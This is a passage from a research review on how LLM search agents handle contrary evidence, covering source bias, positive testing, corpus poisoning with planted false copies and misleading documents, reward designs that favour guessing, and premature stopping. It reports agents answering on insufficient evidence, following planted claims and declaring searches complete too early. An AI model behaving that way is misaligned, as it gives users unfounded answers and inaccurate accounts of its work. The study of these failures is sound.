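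The order of search results affected which documents Opus 5 opened, and it affected MiniMax's answers even after MiniMax had opened the right documents. When a document supporting the wrong answer was listed first, Opus 5 opened one supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but it gave the wrong answer in up to 43 percent of the rest. MiniMax opened a document supporting the right answer in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of them. A user's wrong guess had not detectably worsened Opus 5's results, so a model can resist a user's suggestion and still leave better evidence unread because it is lower on the page. Order may also have worsened results in the first experiment, because a query containing the guessed name moves that author's documents up the list.

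The third experiment tested whether past work keeps an agent pursuing an unproductive line of search. Reaching the answer required following a chain of four documents, while a second chain did not lead to the answer. Xiao and Yu added ten fabricated searches along the second chain to the agent's history, then gave it 12 new tool calls. For comparison, they ran the agent with either no history or ten searches of unrelated documents, matched for format and length. They counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the first chain.

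With no history, all nine models tested switched every time. After the unrelated history, eight still did, and Qwen3-Next switched in 87 percent of runs. After the dead-end history, Qwen3-Next switched in only 23.5 percent. Seven other models switched between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points less often than after the unrelated history, and MiniMax was unaffected. The length of the history can't account for these differences, but the wording of the task might partly explain them, because the prompt included an instruction to continue "from where you left off", which an agent could take to mean staying on the same path.

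Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people will defend their own past choices more than other people's, and in Hart and colleagues' analysis the preference for agreeable material was stronger among the more committed. Xiao and Yu tested this by describing the same earlier work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. They found no statistically clear difference in any model, though Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was described as a previous assistant's, the opposite of what commitment would predict. The models seem to have followed the direction of the earlier searches regardless of whose they were.

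### Preferences for sources by name

A model may also choose a document because of who published it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models consistently favoured certain outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

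Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the outlets' names. When the experimenters swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

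Models also prefer some sources to others when they cannot have encountered any of them before. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two conflicting claims about an invented person or thing, such as two dates of birth, and attributed each claim to an invented source. Eleven of the models favored claims from both government bodies and newspapers over claims from private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less favored source could reverse the preference. Because the models could not have known either claim, they had no earlier belief to protect and were judging credibility.

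Preferences of this kind persist when agents do their own searching, at least for shops, hotels and academic papers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of search results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting the cases in which an agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the agent generally favoured and the better one from a site it disfavoured, the typical agent picked the worse item 68 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the sites were reversed. Swapping the site names on equally suitable items also changed which ones the agents chose.

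Part of this preference comes from assumptions about missing information. Some agents justified choosing a shop's product by assuming that the shop was cheap, although the listing gave no price. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, five models chose the favoured shop 2.8 to 28.3 points less often. But most of the preference remained, and two of the models still chose the favoured shop about nine times in ten.

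Ordinary training can also create a preference for one source where the model had none. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on examples in which one shop had the better product 80 percent of the time. The models then chose that shop in 70 to 75 percent of cases where the two products were equally good. They had learned a rule of thumb that was usually right in training and kept applying it where it no longer helped.

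A preference for certain documents counts as avoidance of contrary evidence only if it depends on what the agent currently believes. Suppose an agent investigating the Orrin Bay festival trusts official records more than newspapers, as most of Schuster and colleagues' models did. It will tend to open the arts committee's minutes before the newspaper preview, and so read evidence against the user's guess of Verrill. If the minutes named Verrill and the newspaper named Amsel, it would still open the minutes first. An agent avoiding contrary evidence would open whichever source agreed with its current belief.

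None of these three studies made that comparison. Khan and colleagues came closest by varying the outlet's name separately from the article's political leaning, but they did not first establish what the models believed about each event. A source preference can still leave an agent with one-sided evidence if the outlets it trusts mostly take the same side. If an agent's preferred outlets all named Verrill as the director, it would read mainly about Verrill, even after it came to believe that the director was Amsel.

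## Searching for support instead of refutation

An agent also decides what to ask, so it can bias its evidence before it has any documents to choose from. When it asks only questions that should get a yes if its current answer is right, it may get many yeses and never learn that the answer is wrong. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960, often with a number puzzle that researchers now also give to language models.

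### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted. Wason asked them to use as few sets as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", which is much broader than most rules that 2, 4, 6 suggests.

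The table follows one 19-year-old student, who took 17 minutes.

| Test or announcement | Her reason for the test | Experimenter's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Fits |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order | Fits |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Fits |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added each time | Fits |
| **Rule: add two each time** | | Wrong |
| 2, 6, 10 | Middle number is the average of the others | Fits |
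| 1, 50, 99 | Same reason | Fits |
| **Rule: the middle number is the average** | | Wrong |
| 3, 10, 17 | Seven added each time | Fits |
| 0, 3, 6 | Three added each time | Fits |
| **Rule: neighbouring numbers differ equally** | | Wrong |
| 12, 8, 4 | Same number subtracted each time | Does not fit |
| **Rule: add the same number each time** | | Wrong |
| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order | Fits |
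| **Rule: any three numbers in order** | | Right |

Her first four tests all increased by two, so they could not distinguish "add two each time" from the true rule. The set 2, 6, 10 would have refuted that guess, but she tried it only after the experimenter rejected the guess. Her next three announcements were nearly the same rule in different words. Wason saw this in other students too, and suggested that rewording a rule made them think they had changed it.

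Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 began with a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six tried an average of 8.0 sets before their first announcement, compared with 3.7 for the 22. For each reason a student gave, Wason also took the sets the student tested from then on and divided the number that contradicted the reason by the number that agreed with it. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Even after the experimenter rejected a rule, the student's next set fitted that rule more than half the time.

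Some students may have announced a rule just to find out whether it was right, since the experimenter would tell them. Wason thought this unlikely, because a student could easily test a rule without help. Students may also have announced rules early because they were asked to use few sets.

### When a positive test can refute

Wason described the students as relying on confirming evidence. Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that the students were following a positive test strategy, testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a yes. The answer can still be no, which would refute the hypothesis. Whether a no is possible depends on how the guessed rule overlaps the true one. The table shows this for the guess "increasing by two" under different true rules.

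| True rule | How the guess relates to it | A test the guess says will fit | A test the guess says will not fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing numbers | Lies inside it | 6, 8, 10 fits, as every such test must | 2, 4, 7 fits, which refutes the guess |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps it | 1, 3, 5 does not fit, which refutes the guess | 4, 6, 2 fits, which refutes the guess |
| Consecutive even numbers | Surrounds it | 1, 3, 5 does not fit, which refutes the guess | 2, 4, 7 does not fit, and no such test can refute the guess |

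Wason deliberately designed his task so that people's guesses would be narrower than the true rule. When the guess is instead broader than the rule, someone who tries only sets that break the guess will never discover the mistake. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": testing cases that the hypothesis says will fail, and testing cases that are most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. The second is the sound strategy, and in many situations it means using a positive test, a case that the hypothesis says will succeed.

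A tester usually can't know how the guess overlaps the truth, but may know roughly how common the property is. Let *p(t)* be the share of all cases that have the property, and *p(h)* the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let *z⁺* be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and *z⁻* the chance that a negative test does. Then

z⁺ = 1 − [p(t) − z⁻ · (1 − p(h))] / p(h).

If the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, so that both shares equal *p*, this becomes

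z⁺ = z⁻ · (1 − p) / p.

Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to refute the hypothesis whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and 100 of the 1,000 have a proposed set of risk factors, including 60 who have the disease. Examining a patient with the risk factors refutes the hypothesis 40 percent of the time, because 40 of those 100 don't have the disease. Examining one of the other 900 refutes it only 4.4 percent of the time, because 40 of them have the disease.

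Increasing triples are also a minority, about one in six if the numbers come from a large range. The argument fails for Wason's task because the guess, "increasing by two", covers only a tiny fraction of the triples that fit the true rule.

Klayman and Ha also cite a version of the task in which Tweney and colleagues used the label "DAX" for triples that fitted the rule and "MED" for all others. People made even fewer negative tests than usual but succeeded more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. A shortage of negative tests is therefore not enough to explain failure.

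The most important property of a search agent's query is whether its results could show the agent to be wrong. In the Orrin Bay example, an agent that thinks Verrill directed the 2011 festival could look up a full list of his engagements. This is a positive test, and if the festival were missing, that would be strong evidence that he didn't direct it. A keyword search for "Daniel Verrill Orrin Bay 2011" is a weaker test, because pages that name only Amsel may not appear. A user's wrong guess misled two of the models in Xiao and Yu's experiment in this way.

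The neutral query "who directed the 2011 festival?" also fits the positive test strategy, even though it leaves out the agent's guess. Klayman and Ha's definition of a positive test includes starting from a case known to have the property and checking whether it fits the hypothesis. Here the agent would start from whoever the records list as director and check whether the name is Verrill.

### Language models on the same task

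*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wason's puzzle for language models. It covers eight different models but gives the total as eleven, because three from the Qwen3 family are counted twice, once with visible reasoning (a written chain of thought before each reply) and once without.

Each episode begins with three numbers that satisfy four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have their largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of 3. The model guesses the rule, proposes a new triple, is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns. Unlike Wason's students, it is never told whether a guess is right. There are four groups of four rules, with five starting triples per group. Each rule is the hidden rule once for each of its group's triples,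 which gives 80 test episodes.

To measure how the models tested their guesses, Jhaveri and colleagues had another model turn each guess into a short program, then ran the program on the next triple. A triple is compatible if it fits the guess and incompatible if it does not. With *I* and *C* as the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in episode *e*, the ratio is

I:C = Σ_e I_e / Σ_e C_e.

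The count stops at the first correct guess, or covers the whole episode if no guess is correct. Wason compared each reason with all the sets that followed it, so the students' ratios are not on the same scale. The table shows the results with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Visible reasoning | Success | I:C ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 21% | 0.15 |
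| Qwen3-14B | Off | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 21% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 11% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | On | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | On | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 73% | 0.66 |

The paper's text gives success rates of 6 to 78 percent, but in its results 78 percent appears only with prompts designed to encourage disconfirming tests. The highest rate with the ordinary prompt is 73 percent. Every ratio is below 1, so all the models mostly tested triples that fitted their current guess.

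Jhaveri and colleagues found that higher ratios went with higher success, both among models with visible reasoning and among models without it, when runs with special prompts were included. If the eleven results without special prompts are pooled across both groups, the rank correlation is only about 0.1, because visible reasoning changes success and the ratio in opposite directions. In all three Qwen3 models, switching it on raised success by 8 to 15 points and cut the ratio by more than half. Those gains must have come from something other than more disconfirming tests.

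The pattern also varies within models. Ten of the eleven configurations allow a comparison between unsolved episodes and solved ones, with the latter counted only up to the first correct guess. The ratio was higher in solved episodes for six configurations and lower for the other four, which all use one of the two smaller Qwen3 models.

A model can also fail because it never comes up with the right rule. In another experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of twelve candidate rules and told them that each was equally likely. Success rose to between 69 and 79 percent with only four tests. Some of this was luck, because an episode counts as solved if any guess is correct, and five different guesses would include the right rule 42 percent of the time. But the models did much better than that, so coming up with the right rule was probably a large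 part of the original difficulty. Higher ratios still correlated with success in this version, though only moderately (rank correlation of 0.34).

The ratio treats every compatible test as confirmatory, which is the weakness Klayman and Ha identified. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But three of the sixteen test rules (all primes, all cubes and all ending in 1) each fit less than 1 percent of possible triples. If the hidden rule is "all end with 1" and the model guesses "all odd", the compatible test 3, 5, 7 gets a no and refutes the guess. An incompatible test could not refute it, because any triple containing an even number also breaks the hidden rule.

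These results are better evidence of a habit of positive testing than of avoidance, because no user has suggested an answer and nothing in the task rewards a model for keeping its first guess. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates and ratios are a poor guide to those of current models.

### Guesses as search queries

Queries on the open web are harder to classify as compatible or incompatible because there is no fixed set of possible tests. *LiveBrowseComp* instead examines how much agents know before they search, where their queries come from, and what happens when search cannot support the right answer. It concludes that search agents mostly just verify what they already know.

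First, agents know a great deal before they search. BrowseComp is a set of difficult questions meant to require long web searches. With every tool disabled, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5 percent of them correctly in at least one of four attempts, and the weakest of the six models tested answered 20.4 percent.

Second, more than half of the queries began in the model's own reasoning, and that share grew as the search went on. In later rounds it was above 60 percent according to the paper's text, but 70 to 80 percent according to a chart caption in The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

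A query can come from the model's own reasoning and still be an attempt to refute its answer. In the good run of the Orrin Bay example, the agent noticed that the preview supporting Verrill predated the festival, so it searched for a change of director. No document had mentioned a change, so the query would count as model-originated, yet it led the agent to the notice appointing Amsel. The measure shows that agents search from their own ideas, but not whether those ideas support or challenge the current answer.

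The experimenters then built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, to remove the advantage of memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. All the models scored below 2 percent without tools. With tools they scored 28.0 to 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its scores for individual models give drops of 14 to 36. Human searchers solved about 30 percent of the questions on both benchmarks, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research.

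Memory therefore helps agents search, but it would help even agents with no confirmation bias. An agent that already suspects the right answer can check it with one good query, while an agent without a guess has to work through the clues. On BrowseComp, agents finished many questions in very few turns, but they rarely did so on the new benchmark. Even a rational agent would stop sooner if it started with a well-founded guess.

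### What happens when support is missing

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document library. The experimenters removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

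| Model | No tools | Search with support removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search as "a confirmation channel" for their own hypotheses and lose direction when they don't find confirmation. But an agent defending its prior would have kept the answer it remembered and scored close to 26 percent. Even if the model already knew every correct answer in the second column, the agents failed to give about three quarters of the answers they could produce from memory.

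The agents may have abandoned those answers because they took the lack of support seriously. Suppose an agent remembers Amsel as the festival's director and gives her a probability of 0.6. It expects a search to find support for an answer 80 percent of the time if the answer is right and 10 percent of the time if it is wrong. After one search without support, the probability that Amsel is right falls to

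(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.25.

This update is correct for an agent that doesn't know someone has removed the notice and the minutes. If the two documents naming Verrill are still there, the agent has a good reason to switch to him. The paper argues that a robust agent should discount uninformative results and keep a plausible answer, but a failed search is informative when the agent had reason to expect it to find support.

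That does not justify every lost answer. BrowseComp questions have many possible answers, so a remembered name with a probability of 0.25 may still be more likely than any other single name. If so, an agent that has to answer should give it. Dropping it for a less likely name would suggest that the hard negatives misled the agent, which is a different fault from protecting a prior.

Differences in the instructions could also explain part of the drop. The prompt for answering without tools told models to commit to a candidate and make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt told them to cross-check sources, note uncertainty and avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that followed the second prompt might decline to give a name that no document supported, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong name. The two columns also come from separate runs, so some searching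 agents may never have generated the answer that the same model gave from memory as a candidate.

Agents also made little use of support when it was available. In the runs that traced the origin of queries, the experimenters counted evidence for the right answer as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. Agents used between 24.7 percent (GLM-5.1) and 32.2 percent (DeepSeek v3.2) of this evidence. An agent seeking confirmation should have used it if it already favoured the right answer, but if it favoured a wrong one, ignoring the evidence might have protected its belief. The published rates combine both cases and count evidence as unused if the agent returned to it after more than three rounds.

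## Stopping before the decisive evidence

An agent that answers "Verrill" with six tool calls left, without having seen the minutes, may have stopped because another page could prove it wrong. It may also have stopped just because the newspaper preview gave it a name, in which case it would have stopped just as soon if the preview had named Amsel. An experimenter can't separate these explanations from one run, but can by varying the content of the first page across runs. An agent that is protecting a belief has a reason to stop after a page that supports the belief and to keep looking after one that doesn't, whereas an agent that is only looking for an answer should stop after either.

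### Copies of a claim

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *ECHOSPEC*, gave search agents 1,114 questions that each required facts from more than one article. The agents could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times and received three passages per query. For each question, one known passage stated the answer. A language model wrote short pages that asserted a wrong answer without support, and the experimenters added one, three or eight paraphrases of that claim to the collection. They left the passage with the right answer in place, so the agents could still retrieve it.

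With eight copies, agents got wrong 58 to 73 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without any. The agents tested were five general-purpose models and seven released agents trained by reinforcement learning. With a single copy, four of these models got 29 to 48 percent wrong. A model with 32 billion parameters switched to the false answer about as often as one with 7 billion.

Search-R1, an agent trained by Jin and colleagues, was asked when the man whose architect was William Flannery entered publishing. It searched for Flannery and got three copies of the claim that his client, William Randolph Hearst, had entered publishing in 1890. It answered 1890 without looking up Hearst, whose article gives 1887.

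To find out what was ending the searches, Yang and colleagues made a second set of copies from the same text, replacing the wrong answer with the right one. Search-R1 searched 2.49 times per question with no copies, and about 1.9 times with eight copies, whether the claim was true (1.89) or false (1.91). But the true copies raised accuracy in the four models from 17–26 percent to 48–57 percent, while the false ones lowered it to 5–9 percent.

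If Search-R1 had been protecting answers it remembered, the two sets should have had different effects, because true claims would agree with its memory more often than false ones. The comparison is weaker for questions on which the model remembered nothing. In those cases, its belief came from the first copy, and an agent that avoids having any answer tested would also stop after either a true or a false claim. But such an agent would not be responding to contrary evidence, because it would have no information about whether the next page would agree. The simplest explanation is that Search-R1 stopped because a passage had given it an answer.

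Stopping at that point would make sense if the three results were independent. Suppose an agent is undecided between two answers and each page is right 70 percent of the time. Three independent pages that agree raise the probability that their answer is correct to 93 percent, but three copies of one page leave it at 70 percent. An agent that counts copies as separate sources will therefore treat the question as settled too early.

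The next table covers the questions that each version of Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without copies. Arrows show the change from one false copy to eight.

| Version | Reached the true passage (%) | Gave the false answer after reaching it (%) | Gave the false answer without reaching it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search training | 52.6 → 20.1 | 39.2 → 30.8 | 52.2 → 69.7 |
| Exact-match reward | 72.0 → 31.2 | 27.0 → 33.7 | 56.8 → 81.9 |
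| Reward with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4 → 22.1 | 31.2 → 24.5 | 66.3 → 84.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at acquiring evidence rather than weighing it. The formula in *DRNOISE* for separating the two gives slightly more mixed results. For the exact-match version, the overall rate of false answers rises from about 35 percent with one copy to 67 percent with eight. It would have risen to about 48 percent if only the chance of reaching the true passage had changed. Most of the remaining increase comes from runs that missed the passage and followed eight copies more readily than one. Some of those runs may have had no other evidence to use, because the copies had also displaced other useful pages.

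Early stopping and crowded results can both keep a model from seeing the true passage. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 search at least three times and hid any page it had already seen. Requiring the extra searches cut the rate of false answers from 40 to 20 percent when there was one copy, compared with only hiding seen pages, but only from 64 to 56 percent when there were eight. Stopping too soon therefore explains about half of the false answers with one copy and a much smaller share with eight.

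Some of the extra searches were also poor tests. When asked who wrote the song "The Story", Search-R1 read copies naming Tim Hanseroth, searched for "Tim Hanseroth", and found that he writes songs for the singer. That would have been true whether or not he wrote this one, which was by Phil Hanseroth. The agent also stopped well below its search limit on average. With eight copies in the collection, it searched 1.94 times when the limit was four and 2.02 times when the limit was eight.

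### How an exact-match reward teaches guessing

The exact-match reward that Jin and colleagues used pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, meaning a refusal to answer because the evidence is insufficient. If the agent's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing is worth *p* on average and abstaining is worth nothing, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer instead lost λ points, guessing would be worth p − (1 − p)λ, and the agent should answer only if

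p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the threshold is one half. Exact match sets λ to 0, which makes the threshold zero.

Training reinforces this behaviour by comparing runs. Suppose an agent attempts the Orrin Bay question five times, and its searches never return the notice or the minutes. Three runs answer Verrill, one abstains, and one guesses Amsel without evidence. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the lucky guess scores +2.0 and each of the other four runs scores −0.5. The update makes the guess more likely and the abstention less likely, although what the agent had read justified only the abstention. If no run guesses correctly, all five get the same reward and score 0, so an abstention never scores above 0.

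Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward, using a prompt that allowed it to abstain, and tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted. Before training, the model abstained on 47 percent of these questions. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3 and 14 percent, depending on the run.

The training may have impaired judgment less than these figures suggest. Every model abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the passage was missing than when it was available, so most abstentions reflected a general tendency to abstain. The prompt also affected how often models abstained. The released version of Search-R1 abstained on 0.2 percent of the deleted-evidence questions under its own prompt and on 36.6 percent under one that permitted abstention, but under the second prompt it also abstained on 30.2 percent of the questions whose evidence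 was intact.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents rarely abstained, declining 0.2 to 1.7 percent of questions when training gave no reward for it. When abstaining earned 0.05 points, an agent trained from scratch declined 99.9 percent of questions and answered none correctly. This was far from the best policy, because the same training without that reward produced an agent that was right 49 percent of the time. Declining takes no searching, so the model probably found the small, certain reward before it had learned to earn the larger one. A model that had first learned from 5,000 example searches declined only 24 percent of questions, even when abstaining earned 0.2 points. Rewards can therefore make agents stop earlier or later, but training does not reliably find the policy that earns the most.

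The incentive to guess explains early stopping less fully. Exact match doesn't penalize another search, but checking an answer raises the score only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training corpora rarely provide such cases, because a passage that states an answer is usually right. An extra search also brings the agent closer to its limit, where it may end with no answer and score 0.

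But the untrained model already stopped early. In a test with a different retriever, Qwen2.5-7B searched 1.22 times per question before exact-match training and 2.51 times after, so the reward taught it to search more. The training also didn't always make a model more likely to follow copies. With eight copies, training raised the rate of false answers from 62.5 to 71.5 percent for Qwen2.5-3B but lowered it from 70.0 to 66.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

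Changing the reward did not fix early stopping either. The third version in the table lost points for wrong answers, earned them for justified abstentions, and trained on collections that included false copies. It abstained more often than the exact-match version but followed the false copies about as often when there were eight of them. Yang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, and this model rarely searched past the copies.

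### Answering on insufficient evidence

Agents also answer too soon when nobody has planted a false claim. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench, which grades the evidence at each step of a run, in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* They collected 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions and had a language model judge whether each set of search results was clear and whether it was sufficient. Evidence that was both counted as good.

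Qwen2.5-7B gave a final answer without reaching good evidence in 63.1 percent of runs. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered this to 51.1 percent, and the average for four agents trained by reinforcement learning was 35.3 percent. An appendix reports 76.5 percent for trained agents that answered before reaching good evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the 35.3 percent in the main results.

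Both figures depend on a lenient standard, because the judging model was given each query and its results but not the original question. If an agent searched for William Flannery's client, a page naming Hearst would count as sufficient even if it didn't give the date Hearst entered publishing, which the original question required. An agent that stopped there would be counted as having reached "good" evidence, so the main figure may understate premature answering on questions that take several steps. On the other hand, the measure would miss cases where an agent combines several results that are each insufficient.

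The improvement with training is compatible with the loss of abstention that Yang and colleagues found. Agents that search more will reach good evidence more often and so answer less often without it, but they may still guess when a search finds nothing. Training also raised the share of runs that made the opposite error, reaching good evidence but giving no answer, from 3.0 to 8.5 percent. Search-R1 had the lowest rate of premature answers, at 22.6 percent, and the highest rate of this second error, at 18.7 percent.

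Shao and colleagues also found that agents answered at similar points in a run whether or not they had already reached good evidence, especially the models without search training. Accuracy differed much more, with trained agents correct 31.6 percent of the time with good evidence and 8.4 percent without supporting evidence. Waiting for better evidence would probably have helped, although some of that gap may exist because easy questions yield both good evidence and right answers.

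### One misleading document

DRNOISE tests stronger models and allows them up to 100 rounds, which leaves ample room to keep searching. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all of its March shipments on time. No accurate document states the answer, so the agent has to combine certificate records with shipping records. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier. The experimenters then add one ordinary-looking trade review that names the wrong one.

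That document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that did well without it: Gemini 3.5 Flash, MiMo v2.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Between 73 and 98 percent of their previously correct answers changed to the planted one. GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of its runs that found a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16 percent. The tasks did not always require a complete set, since without the document GPT-5.4 answered 81 of them correctly but found a complete set in only 45.

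The planted document did much less harm when the model did not have to search. Given all the records at once, GPT-5.4 answered all 100 tasks correctly without the planted document and 91 with it. It could reconcile the evidence, but when it had to search, it often stopped before finding it. Early stopping does not explain every failure. In two of the three closely examined trajectories, the agent gave the planted answer after a search had already returned records that refuted it.

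A small tendency to stop at each step can produce a large error when the truth takes several steps to establish. Suppose that an agent has seen the false answer and needs *m* further steps to refute it, and that before each step it stops with probability *s*. Even if it always answers correctly after reaching the refutation, it gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m.

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is 67 percent. A larger budget does not help, because the agent stops searching before it uses up the budget it has.

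A true document that states its answer outright influences the model in a similar way. When the experimenters replaced one set of records with a direct and correct report, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12 to 63 percent. The model did not accept all direct statements equally, however. When the planted answer came from a trade review, the model adopted it in 84 percent of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 54 percent when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post.

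Newer agents stop early in other kinds of work too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed a hard version of the shopping test in *CAVEAT* 50 times, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results when a later page had a better one. In both successful and failed runs, agents often declared that they had searched enough. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,267 changes that agents had made to software documentation. In 30.1 percent of them, the agent had edited the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date. The agents probably didn't leave those pages unopened to avoid contrary evidence, because an outdated help page doesn't contradict anything they believe.

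### Searching on after useless results

If these agents were simply impatient, they would also give up quickly on a search tool that had stopped working. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested this with questions that each came with ten paragraphs to search and a limit of eight actions. In one condition, every search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. At each step, the experimenters also copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result had been useful, so that asking could not affect the original run.

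The agents labelled the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five such labels in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 percent of questions and otherwise generally kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point. When the experimenters made it answer, it got 114 of them right from memory.

The basic prompt did not tell agents their budget or that a missing answer counted as wrong, so a long search might have been reasonable. Adding both facts made the smaller models answer, but mostly on the last permitted action, in response to the deadline rather than the results. Doubling the limit from eight actions to sixteen moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain in accuracy on the failing tool.

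The experimenters tested whether agents give up because useless results have accumulated. They compared runs at the same step, some in which the agent had judged every result useless and others in which it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If accumulation made agents give up, they should answer more often in the first group. Without help, the four open-weight models answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often in that group. This is partly sensible, since an agent with a useful result has more to base an answer on. A separate analysis that accounted for earlier useful results still found that each further useless result slightly lowered the smaller models' chance of answering.

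Other agents also keep searching long after it has stopped being worthwhile. Pagadala and colleagues gave a Nemotron model the decisive passage at the start of 51 runs. In 19 of them, it searched until it reached its 20-round limit and then returned no text when asked for an answer. The empty replies may reflect a technical fault as much as a bad decision. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training agents to search document collections, describes a run in which GLM 4.5 Air used up 200 steps trying to verify every part of an answer and never gave one.

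An exact-match reward cannot explain these late stops, because an agent that runs out of actions scores 0 and a guess might score 1. The early and late stops better fit a crude rule in which the agent stops when a passage offers an answer and otherwise continues. Search-R1 stopped after about two searches when copies supplied an answer, and it used its whole budget on 45 percent of questions when the tool returned nothing relevant. The rule is only approximate, since Search-R1 answered another 27 percent of those questions from memory after one or two searches, and Nemotron continued even after retrieving the answer.

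An agent can avoid contrary evidence by stopping only if its expectation of what the next search will return determines whether it searches again. In most of these agents it does not, even when they have judged the last five results useless and the next is almost certain to be useless too. An early stop in such an agent is therefore weak evidence of avoidance, even if the page it missed would have proved it wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. At the same step, it was 12 points more likely to answer after a longer failure than after a shorter one, though it still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where it should have given up. A model that can stop because it expects further evidence to be useless is also better able to stop because it expects that evidence to contradict its answer, so this kind of avoidance deserves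 more attention in stronger models than in the small ones that supply most of the data.

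## Evidence that is read and then ignored

Evidence non-uptake means obtaining a result and proceeding without using it. For example, an agent may find and open the arts committee's minutes and still answer "Verrill". This is not active information avoidance, because the agent looked. Golman and colleagues use "avoidance" more broadly, to include cases where people explain evidence away, but many agents that leave evidence unused continue without explaining it away.

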